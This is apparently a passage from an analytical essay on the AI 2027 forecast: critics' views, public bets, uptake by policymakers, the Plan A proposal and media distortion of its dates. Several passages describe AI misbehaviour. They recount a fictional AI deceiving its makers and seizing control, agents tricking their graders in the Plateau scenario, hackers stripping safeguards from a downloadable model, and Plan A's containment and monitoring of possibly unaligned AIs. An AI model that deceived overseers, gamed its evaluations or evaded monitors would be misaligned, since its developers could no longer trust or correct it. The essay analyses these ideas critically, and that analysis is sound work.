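One of the agreements has not lasted. In November 2025 both sides expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". A year later the team thought that AI might well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The two sides now disagree about the next few years as well as the distant future, so events could settle the matter sooner.

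Narayanan and Kapoor think their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it improves its own successors, according to a footnote in the Asterisk essay. The acceleration at Anthropic is a step in that direction, though people still directed the research. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would also change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Kokotajlo and Collier thought that working assistants were arriving in 2026. People can disagree about whether any of them is general enough to count, and the two sides do not seem to have agreed on a test beforehand.

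Some readers have looked for a position between the two accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this is hard to do consistently, because the accounts disagree about what causes what. They expect that if their own account is wrong, it will be wrong "wholesale". Others have rejected the choice between the two accounts. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objected that AI is far harder to know than electricity or the internet. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* discusses both papers and proposes a third view, that AI is a social technology.

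### Scenarios with other endings

Critics can also respond with a scenario of their own, as Yitzi did in *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*. The *AI 2027* team joked that it was optimistic only for people who really do not want AGI soon, since everything else in it is frightening. The intelligence explosion still happens in Yitzi's scenario, only later, so the disagreement is more about dates than about danger.

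*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, departs further from *AI 2027*. It presents five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. It arranges them by whether progress is gradual or fast, because AI automates research, and by whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

In Plateau, companies run out of good training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. Early in 2027 the leading company bets on one last training run, five times larger than any before it. In one ending the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people go on using cheap and helpful tools. In the other it succeeds, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated attacks follows. The outcome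 depends on whether a technique works, which no government can decide, and not on a committee's decision as it does in *AI 2027*.

The five scenarios came from a longer process than combining two variables with two values each, which gives only four combinations. The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors and kept nine it considered important for policy and reasonably independent of one another. The nine included whether AI could make research at least three times faster, and whether at least 20 countries and regions would sign a binding safety agreement. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and then revised those with help from 20 experts. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict,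 but the experts suggested a long stand-off, and the team used both endings.

The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and readers should not infer any. Ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 worlds, and the team sometimes did this for reasons unrelated to likelihood. It left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. It also assumed that an arms race would happen only if AI could automate research, which some readers would dispute.

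*AI 2027* is easier to check than the centre's set of ten endings because it has a single main line, and readers have already been able to grade its early chapters. Almost any outcome will resemble one of the ten endings, so the set as a whole can hardly be proved wrong. The set is more useful to someone choosing a policy. An official can use it to ask whether a proposed law would still help if progress stalled, and is less likely to conclude that everything depends on 2027. However, the set is not an independent check on *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts consulted and the centre took its upper limits for computing power partly from their project.

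### The bets

The authors confirmed two public bets within weeks of publication. In one, Diego Basch bet at even odds that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and the software executive Guillermo Rauch will judge the result. Even odds make sense for the authors only if they think the milestone is more likely than not by then. Lifland's median at the time was 2030, so by his own forecast the authors were more likely to lose.

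Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*, risking eight times what he could win. The possible judges include Tetlock, Zvi Mowshowitz and the three best AIs of the day. In a round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, its author disagreed with Kokotajlo about these terms and wrote that the team was "basically giving money away". Collier later called the older forecast "frighteningly accurate", so *AI 2027* could lose this bet and still be a good forecast.

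### Could stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

Some critics object to publishing such scenarios at all. Language models learn from internet text, which now includes a detailed account of an AI that deceives its makers and takes over. The critics worry that a model might learn from such stories how AIs are supposed to behave, and then behave that way itself. Alexander, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland responded on 18 July 2025 in an AI Futures Project post, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

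The scenario's own account of misalignment partly supports their position. Agent-4 gets its goals from training that rewards success, and its developers can't always check whether it is honest, so a model that had never read a story about hostile AI could acquire the same goals. Stories might still add to the risk, for example by giving a model ideas for avoiding detection. A developer worried about this could try leaving such stories out of the training data, which would sacrifice far less than ending public discussion of the danger.

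## What have policymakers done with these scenarios?

The US Vice President has said that he read a paper that was almost certainly *AI 2027*, and a member of the British House of Lords has cited the scenario in Parliament. It is much harder to show that a scenario changed a government's decision, because an official can read one without believing it or cite it to support a view they already held.

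### What JD Vance said

Vice President JD Vance has read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In a May 2025 podcast interview, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (automatic transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). Vance did not name the paper, but Douthat had questioned Kokotajlo about his forecast on 15 May (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025), and he reminded Vance that the podcast's last guest had prophesied "imminent AI-driven doom".

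Vance does not seem to have accepted the scenario's timetable. When Douthat asked whether AI would transform the economy during the administration, Vance replied that people had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but that there are now more tellers, doing more productive jobs. Douthat remarked that this was slow change compared with the predictions, and Vance agreed. He worried more about teenagers becoming attached to chatbots, and about AI making bank accounts insecure or disrupting communications from space.

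Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (PRC is the People's Republic of China). He hoped Pope Leo XIV would offer guidance, because the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the changes AI would bring (also quoted in Catholic World Report, 2025).

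People who wanted the scenario to influence Washington have disagreed about this answer. Some considered it a failure, because Vance had read a story in which a race kills almost everyone and still gave the race as a reason not to pause. Others were impressed that he treated a pause as conceivable. In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 appeared, he had told a Paris summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). "I don't know" is a softer position than that, but Douthat had raised the subject, and Vance made no commitment. In the same month as the interview, the Commerce Department withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Policy was still moving in the direction the administration had chosen before AI 2027 came out.

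### Citations and other contacts

The clearest citation of a scenario in a legislature came on 22 January 2026, when a member of the House of Lords asked how the British government was preparing for "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister described the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and its partners abroad, but did not mention the scenario. Another member asked for a timetable for legislation on superintelligence, and the minister replied about existing regulators. A third asked how people would keep control of autonomous systems, and the minister discussed the Moon landing, Henry Ford and £500 million of investment.

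The Lords held two other debates on advanced AI that month, and the members who opened them had other sources for their concern. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems might "evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and began by thanking the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI wants the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. By July more than 125 British lawmakers had backed its campaign (Fortune, 2026). Growing interest in Parliament is therefore weak evidence of AI 2027's influence, since members could have become concerned without reading it.

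The American record is similar. On 25 June 2025, less than three months after AI 2027 appeared, a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* called the level of awareness at the hearing "unthinkable just months ago". The timing is consistent with AI 2027 having had an influence, but Krishnamoorthi's remark does not show where he got the idea. Newsday reported that many members at a House roundtable in April 2026 were worried about what Anthropic had disclosed about its Mythos model. Such disclosures by companies about their own products may alarm legislators more than any forecast does.

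Officials have also had more direct contact with the AI Futures Project. Congressional staff have played its tabletop exercise, and the introduction to its *AI 2040* says that discussions with policymakers and national security experts informed the new plan. In a discussion with readers, the team said its first aim was to be correct, its second was to explain its ideas to a wide audience, and targeting powerful groups was "maybe third". One reader objected that people who expected an intelligence explosion within a couple of years would surely start a lobbying group. Kokotajlo answered that his skill was forecasting and that other people would probably be better at advocacy.

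European officials play little part in AI 2027, where the important decisions are made in Washington and Beijing. The scenarios from Brussels give them a larger role. In the Plateau story by the Centre for Future Generations, Europe builds on freely available models while American investment stalls, and companies adapt smaller, cheaper models to local languages. This makes the scenarios more useful to an official in Brussels, though it doesn't show that any official has used them.

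### Does a story about a race encourage racing?

Critics worry that AI 2027 could make officials keener to race. The story is meant to show that racing is disastrous because neither country will control the AI it builds. But an official who believes the part about Chinese spies and doubts the misalignment would learn only that America has a dangerous rival and must move quickly. Vance's answer fits this worry, since he described the danger of Chinese AI ruling Americans and said nothing about American AI escaping its makers' control.

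The slowdown ending may add to the problem. The United States wins in it, so an official could take it as advice on how to win, although the authors do not recommend it.

However, American officials talked about an AI race with China before AI 2027 existed. The June 2025 hearing was titled *Why U.S. AI Must Lead*, and its chairman opened it by asking who would lead AI this century (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). One witness, Beall (2025), said he was grateful for all the headlines about "America's AI race with China", then told the committee that there were two races and that people understood the first, for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. AI 2027 cannot have created a belief that was already so common. It could have strengthened the belief in some readers and weakened it in others, and one interview with one reader can't show which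 effect was larger.

AI 2040 answers that nobody should want to win this race. It says the winner is unlikely to have much of a lead, and people are unlikely to keep control as their AIs become superintelligent. It adds that even if a company did align its AI, a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

Vance's question about what happens if China keeps going needs a different answer. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. That seems reasonable while Chinese developers are following American ones, but the argument gets weaker as they catch up, because they can still make their own discoveries when there are none left to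 copy.

### How official scenarios differ

The AI Futures Project points out that governments already use scenarios for events they cannot predict. It cites the American military, which plays out wars over Taiwan in great detail, as well as intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic-preparedness offices. These scenarios treat probability differently from AI 2027. A war game can begin with the invasion, and a pandemic exercise with the outbreak. The organisers want to know whether the plans, supplies and chain of command would work, which they can test without deciding how likely the disaster is.

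Climate planners often start with a goal and work backward. One of the project's examples is a roadmap to net zero emissions by 2050 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. It sets out what the energy sector would have to do to meet that target. Someone who thinks the world will miss the target can still use the roadmap to see which steps are late.

AI 2027 claims that present trends could plausibly lead to human extinction within a few years, so a government has to judge how likely that is before it can decide what to do. The catastrophe is also unfamiliar to officials, because a government can learn from a simulated war or epidemic after it ends, but no government is left after the scenario's race ending. Nearly all the useful decisions in that ending come before anyone is sure of the danger. AI 2040 is more like the climate roadmap because it starts from a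 policy and describes what would follow.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project calls its method for testing policy proposals "scenario scrutiny". Someone with a proposal writes a detailed, plausible story in which governments adopt it and it succeeds. If the story is hard to write, the proposal probably has a flaw, or side effects that its supporters have not admitted. The project thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test. It also thinks people seldom apply it, because testing their own policy may reveal embarrassing problems, and testing a rival's takes a lot of work and does little to help them win an argument.

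A short policy paper could propose that two countries agree to stop training more powerful AIs, and end there. Someone writing a story about that agreement also has to describe the following year, which means deciding who counts the chips, what happens to any that the inspectors miss, and why the next president keeps the agreement. Working out these details may show that the pause needs a time limit or an inspection system that does not yet exist.

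The project also checks how the characters behave, and counts it against a plan if the plan works only when a major country acts against its own incentives. The author can still argue that the country will act that way. One reader objected that this check is useless for the Trump administration, because its tariffs and export controls do not follow from any steady view of the national interest. Another pointed out that every such story rests on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to pause development and who will obey without being forced to. If nobody actually has that authority, adding detail will not fix the plan.

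Another weakness of the method is that the person who wants the policy usually writes the story. Scrutiny by a rival or a game with hostile players would be a harder test.

### What happens in Plan A?

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. In their launch post, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. They do not expect governments to adopt it, but they predict that the consequences in the story would follow if governments did. They compare it with four alternatives, B, C, D and S, which cover the other main ways the United States could respond.

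| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
| 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived without the agreement |
| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable AIs under a limit that both countries raise together |
| 2033 | The United States begins paying each citizen a dividend of $25,000 a year |
| Mid-2030s | Development stops at about the level of the most gifted people |
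| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million a year, after adjustment for falling prices |
| 2040 | People trust aligned AIs with the most dangerous decisions, and superintelligence follows |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not listed as an author, describes how two countries that do not trust each other could enforce the deal. New chips are easier to track than existing ones, since only a few factories can make them and both governments could station inspectors there. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could use the makers' sales records to find many of the rest. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Both countries would move these chips to licensed sites where each could monitor what the other was computing.

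According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, the whole world first stops training new models while the two governments negotiate. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and let outsiders use their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Buteau explains that companies have less reason to race for a breakthrough they can't keep secret. The data centres are also arranged so that if the deal collapses, each side can disable or destroy the computing power before the other seizes an advantage. This arrangement is called "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

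The AIs of the mid-2030s may not be fully aligned, so safety depends mainly on containing them. The connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, compared with less than two hours for the theft in AI 2027. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them for suspicious behaviour, and people read the models' reasoning, which stays understandable to humans. The contained AIs work on alignment. By 2040 they are trustworthy enough for people to give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected politicians still decide ordinary policy.

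The authors do not want the slowdown to last indefinitely, partly because arms treaties fail. Alexander gives the example of New START, a limit on American and Russian nuclear weapons that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. Another reason is the missing 1.5 per cent of chips. The monitored sites would have about 66 times as much computing power, but the authors estimate that a secret project could still reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. These constraints are probably the best example of what scenario scrutiny can contribute, because they turn a general wish to slow down into a rough schedule.

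The story also revealed the risk of a second race, over economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 2, or 1.25, every year. After ten years the ratio would be 1.25¹⁰, or about nine, times as large, which could easily start another arms race. The plan therefore restricts the fastest growth to special zones that all parties can monitor. It still predicts enormous growth, and Alexander argues that this slow future would be richer than the one most enthusiasts for fast AI expect.

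### Could it work?

Semafor wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale", with leaders setting aside politics, personal interest and greed for the sake of humanity. But the reviewer liked its optimism about growth and wondered whether it would persuade more people than the fear in AI 2027 had. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis and that the team would probably annoy a lot of people with "clumsy framing". He hoped others would turn it into something more inspiring.

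China's motive in the story is believable, because its leaders share some of the American fears and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would leave them better off. The American side is less convincing. Alexander says openly that the United States is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave naturally. By the project's own check, this counts against the plan, because it is the American government that must give up a lead. The assumption is acceptable in a story about what America should do, but it makes the story poor evidence that America would do it.

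A reader of the launch post, Tóth Csaba, made a related criticism. The plan needs American leaders to accept by about 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy, and he thought most politicians were far from accepting either. If they did, he expected them to go further than the plan assumes and take over the AI companies, which would be popular and which existing legal powers would allow. The objection is strong because a government frightened enough to sign such a treaty might well refuse to leave the technology in private hands.

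Other doubts concern whether the slowdown is needed. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted more discussion of what should happen if AI's ability to improve itself stalls. Alexander had written that in a world with only modest AI progress, he would be wrong about everything and the plan would not much matter. Another reader disagreed, arguing that a slowdown in that world would delay useful inventions for no benefit. How much it would matter depends on how soon a government would notice its mistake and lift the limits.

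The plan may also be too late. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing it, says it would take one or two years to prepare, so work on a system for 2029 would have to begin by about 2027 or 2028. If the team's November 2026 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, the agreement in the story comes about two years after the milestone that makes it urgent. The team says it wants something like the plan soon, and chose 2029 because the story needed a date.

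Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". Alexander sees the plan as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or weaken safety rules, voters can ask whether the proposal would lead to as good an outcome. He also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that major political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plan ready. If that is the purpose, the plan's reception in its first few months is weak evidence of whether it will succeed.

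### Did the scenarios cause the calls to slow down?

Two months after Plan A appeared, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. The plan could have influenced him, since it also argued for slower progress, but others had already proposed a slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, contains draft treaty text for postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades. The Lords debated a moratorium in January 2026. When Plan A launched, Axios described the Trump administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety, so at least part of that change came before the plan.

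AI 2027 had more time to influence policy and many more powerful readers. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it spread further than the team expected and they think it "helped advance" the debate. That is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in believing it. A scenario can also have an indirect influence by making an idea familiar to someone who later hears it from a colleague without connecting it to the scenario.

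The evidence does not show whether either scenario caused the calls to slow down in the autumn of 2026. Companies had disclosed alarming results about their own models, campaigners had been lobbying legislators, and AI was improving quickly, so the calls might have come at the same time even if the AI Futures Project had published nothing. Stronger evidence would be a draft, memo or testimony in which somebody involved in a decision said that a scenario had changed their mind.

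## How did the scenario reach the public, and what changed on the way?

More people have probably watched films about *AI 2027* than have read it. The website had almost a million visitors in the first few weeks, according to *AI 2027*'s follow-up post on reactions. By March 2026, a single film about the scenario had passed 10 million views. Retellings often left out the authors' uncertainty about dates.

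### The first weeks

According to the same post, 166,000 people watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on *Hard Fork*, the *New York Times* technology podcast, and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Those two audiences probably agree on little, so the scenario did not start out as one political side's cause. Team members spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Someone put a dancing anime girl in front of the scenario's dashboard, and a San Francisco bar played it at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour".

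Hosts concentrated on whatever suited their show. Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, mostly summarised the scenario on their podcast *Risky Business* and then argued about whether an AI could manipulate people. Silver pointed out that good players avoid being manipulated. Konnikova answered that this is easy in poker, where everyone knows their opponent is trying to beat them, but harder in life, where people have to stay open to honest offers of cooperation. The authors enjoyed the argument, but their forecast does not depend on who is right, although a listener who knew the scenario only from that episode might well think it does.

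The scenario's popularity also brought it scrutiny. titotal had planned to ignore it and wait for its predictions to fail, but the scenario kept spreading, so titotal read the code and found the faults in the timeline model.

Interest lasted much longer than it does for most research reports. Sixteen months after publication, Lifland was still explaining the project at length in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By then, a short description was enough for news stories. In July 2026 Axios called the scenario "a 2025 report predicting dire outcomes from AI development", which omits both the second ending and the year 2027.

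### The 80,000 Hours film

The most successful adaptation came from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems. It released Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025) on 9 July 2025 as the first long film on its new YouTube channel, AI in Context. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd, who run and host the channel, say they want to "inform, entertain, and energize". In *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), 80,000 Hours told its newsletter readers that it was time for the wider public to join the conversation about fast AI progress.

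The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The film had 178,000 by its third day and 8.9 million by December. Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, put the total at more than 10 million on 10 March 2026.

The film kept the story and its main themes, which are loss of control, the race between rivals, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It added a presenter, Floyd, who used to act, and a look the producers call cinematic. *AI 2027* said it was not recommending anything, but the film ends with steps viewers can take, including 80,000 Hours' own careers material. One early viewer still felt dread and thought later films should suggest more things to do, especially since much of YouTube's audience is young and many students will graduate after 2027.

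Critics were more concerned about what the film left out. One argued that any account of the scenario should say prominently that its dates depend on the authors' guesses, and that credible critics think the modelling choices largely determined the result, whatever data went in. The critic doubted that people who watched to the end would know either point. Another complained that the film did not make an argument. Viewers who disliked it called it speculative or alarmist, objected to how it set America against China, or thought it too credulous about language models.

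The complaint about caveats seems fair. A half-hour film is too short to explain how time horizons are extrapolated, but one sentence would be enough to say that the scenario's authors thought 2027 was more likely to be too early than too late. Still, the film's title doesn't name a year, so in that respect it is more cautious than the scenario's title.

Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, later played the film's audio to Kokotajlo as "kind of a rough summary" of his forecast before interviewing him. Listeners heard a film's version of a story that itself simplified five research supplements. But Kokotajlo was there to correct it, which he could not do for people watching the film on YouTube.

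Other video makers found that the subject attracted viewers. A BBC World Service film, whose title asked whether this was how AI might destroy humanity, did far better than the BBC's usual videos. The YouTuber Mithuna's video on the scenario got about eight times her average audience. 80,000 Hours' next film, about the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", offers a rough comparison. It cost slightly more and viewers watched a larger share of it, but it had only 2.7 million views by December. It had been out for about three months less, but even in the newer film's first weeks, the older one got more views on most days. The producers think the topic was probably a major reason for the first film's success, along with its story form and constant testing of titles and thumbnails.

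### What did the audience cost, and what do views measure?

80,000 Hours spent 450 hours of staff time and about $50,000 on the first film. It estimated the total cost at about $160,000, which values the staff time at roughly $240 an hour. By December 2025, viewers had watched the film for a total of 1.4 million hours.

| | *AI 2027* film | "MechaHitler" film |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
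| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Each hour of viewing cost 11 cents, or about a fifth of a cent per minute, which is very cheap. The producers guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers are less likely to be the people the organization wants to reach and probably pay less attention. On those assumptions, the equivalent of one reading hour cost between 33 cents and $33.

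YouTube counts plays, so one person can account for several views. Dividing the hours watched by the views gives an average of about nine and a half minutes per view, for a film of about 33 minutes. The average would be the same if a fifth of the views lasted the whole film and the rest ended after three and a half minutes. In that case, about 7 million of the 8.9 million views would have ended before the story had got far.

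The likes add little information. Of the people who pressed "like" or "dislike", 97.3 per cent chose "like", but the 363,000 likes came from only about 4 per cent of views, and people who dislike a film often stop watching instead of pressing "dislike".

Even a viewer who watched to the end may have misunderstood the forecast. Checking this would require asking viewers whether the authors thought AGI by the end of 2027 was more likely than not, or which parts of the story the authors considered guesswork. The producers acknowledge that they lack good data on who watched or whether anyone behaved differently afterwards, and they haven't settled on a measure of success. View counts don't measure changes in attitude, which surveys and experiments can test for.

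### How the most likely year became "the prediction"

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The title used the single most likely year, but many retellings presented it as "the year the authors predict". In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note about this to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings". People who knew the scenario only from a film or a headline would not have seen the note.

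The misunderstanding affected how newspapers reported the team's new model a few weeks later. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and similar articles followed elsewhere. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists what the group considers errors in five publications.

| Publication | Implied that the team had been confident of 2027 | Compared the old most likely year with the new model's output | Treated Lifland's model settings as Kokotajlo's view |
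|---|---|---|---|
| *Guardian* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Daily Mirror* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Independent* | | Yes | Yes |
| *Washington Post* | | Yes | Yes |
| *Inc* | Yes | | |

Comparing a mode with a median can make an unchanged forecast look as if it has moved later. The invented forecaster in the first section had a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030. If that forecaster stated only the mode one year and only the median the next, a reporter could quote both numbers accurately and wrongly conclude that the forecast had slipped by three years.

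The confusion over whose view it was arose because the new model's website opened with Lifland's settings, which gave later dates than Kokotajlo's, and many visitors apparently did not notice the explanation in the corner of the page. The team has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default. The newspapers were not entirely to blame, since the team conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

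In the *Independent*'s article, an accurate quotation failed to correct a misleading comparison. The newspaper quoted a post in which Kokotajlo said that the team's dates had already been later than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", so careful readers had the right information. But it presented the post as his explanation of the new study, while AI Futures Project dates the post to November 2025, before the model was released.

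Kokotajlo's median date for AGI did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030 on a like-for-like comparison, and more than half of that change had happened by August 2025. But "delay" is an odd summary given his earlier views. From the probabilities he gave at the time, the team estimates that his median was about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020, so it had moved about forty years earlier since 2018.

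Some headlines presented the revised forecast as a reprieve. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end. A later date gives people more time to prepare, but Kokotajlo had not said that the danger was smaller.

### Did the earlier dates get the same treatment?

In April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier again, and AI Futures Project gave the update the subheading "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" But on 12 October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that in January Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. The starting date was a year too early and the new one about three years too late, so the article turned a change of two and a half years into one of seven. It was also out of date, because the team had twice moved its dates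 earlier since January.

On 19 November 2026, Defense One reported that month's return to 2027 in Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), whose full headline adds that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The words "may" and "as soon as" preserve the uncertainty that the *Guardian*'s headline had lost. But superintelligence is a later milestone than the superhuman AI researcher, which the AI Futures Project expected in 2027, and a reader could easily confuse the two.

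Mother Jones opened with some of the most frightening quotations it could find, including a warning from Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. It then told readers that the idea of a government being overthrown by May was an outlier, that the people quoted belonged to a small community, and that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. This is probably about as much context as a news article can give, though it helps only those who read past the quotations.

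Lifland and colleagues also shorten their own claims. They titled their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title leaves out that the forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and it omits the post's warning that the hurried modelling may contain errors. "After all" also suggests that the team originally predicted 2027 and then doubted it, a reading they had spent January correcting.

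The news in both January and November was that a forecaster had changed his mind. A forecaster who says every month that AGI will probably arrive around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty, gives reporters nothing new to write. Coverage of revisions will therefore tend to make a forecast look less stable than it is, and readers who see only one revision will also get the direction of the change wrong.

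### Should the title have named a year?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about risks to humanity's survival, suggests giving the public a broad range: leading forecasters can't rule out advanced AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. He thinks this is honest and that many audiences appreciate hearing about uncertainty. He also rejects the scientific norm of staying silent until the evidence is strong, because officials have to act on partial evidence when so much is at stake. A range like his would not have needed changing after any of the revisions the AI Futures Project made between 2025 and 2026.

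The person Ord was advising thought such wording might work with policymakers but less well with friends. This reader also did not understand why the team had chosen 2027 when the medians were 2028 and 2031, and would have picked a year between 2028 and 2030. The reader argued that even 2030 sounds like science fiction to most people, and that if 2027 passes quietly, many will conclude that these forecasters are always wrong and forget the warning.

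One of Kokotajlo's co-authors defended the choice, arguing that a scenario can reasonably use the most likely year if that year falls between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. The co-author said the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because a story written by a committee would have been worse, but accepted that pushing for a date between the two men's medians might have been reasonable. The co-author had also given some weight to telling people that things could get extreme very soon, but said the team had not explicitly considered whether an early date would spread better.

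Another defence compares the scenario to a project plan. A person may expect a job to take six months but list steps that add up to only four, because the other two months are for delays that nobody can name in advance. The four-month version is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise. This justifies the story's date, but it is a weaker reason to put that date in the title, because the colleague would also want to know the six-month estimate.

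A better argument for naming an early year is based on risk. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe within three years has good reason to say so, even though it probably won't happen. Emergency planners routinely give such warnings, but they usually include the probability, while "AI 2027" gives only the year.

By co-author Alexander's own test, the team could defend choosing 2027 but not how it presented the year. He had suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, which put 2027 just inside the range the test allowed. The test also required openness, and the team later admitted that its medians had been hard to find. A title without a year, or a line beneath the title giving the medians, would have kept the dated story and avoided much of the confusion.

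The sequel's title carries a similar risk. The year in *AI 2040* comes from a recommended plan, but someone who has seen only the two titles could conclude that the team now expects everything to happen thirteen years later.

If the intelligence explosion begins in 2027, the first title will look like a correct prediction, even though the authors gave that outcome less than an even chance when they published the scenario. Some readers think the argument matters less than either side supposes. In January 2026, one blogger proposed adding 20 years to the scenario and asked whether that made anyone feel much better.

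### Can a precise document undo its own disclaimers?

One critic thought that *AI 2027* already contained enough statements of uncertainty and that more would not help, because its footnotes, statistics, multiple authors and careful typography suggest reliable research despite them. Few readers reach the supplements, so a warning there would achieve little. The critic considered everyone's dates for AGI to be guesses, including the critic's own, and did not think that spending hours justifying a guess improved it.

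One of the authors replied that the forecasts were informative and that "deeply researched" was still accurate. The author had hesitated to add stronger disclaimers for fear that readers outside the team's own circle would dismiss the work as useless. On whether the project looked academic, the author said that a story is a very unusual format for academia and that the project would have seemed more scholarly without one. The exchange ended with the two agreeing that they disagreed about the value of such forecasts and of scenarios in general.

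The author is right about the format, but that does not answer the objection. Readers could know that *AI 2027* was not a journal article and still be overly impressed by it. They could assume that so much visible work had narrowed down the date, even though the supplements' own ranges ran from 2025 to after 2050. But the critic goes too far in treating all the guesses as equal, since outsiders such as titotal were able to correct the published calculations.

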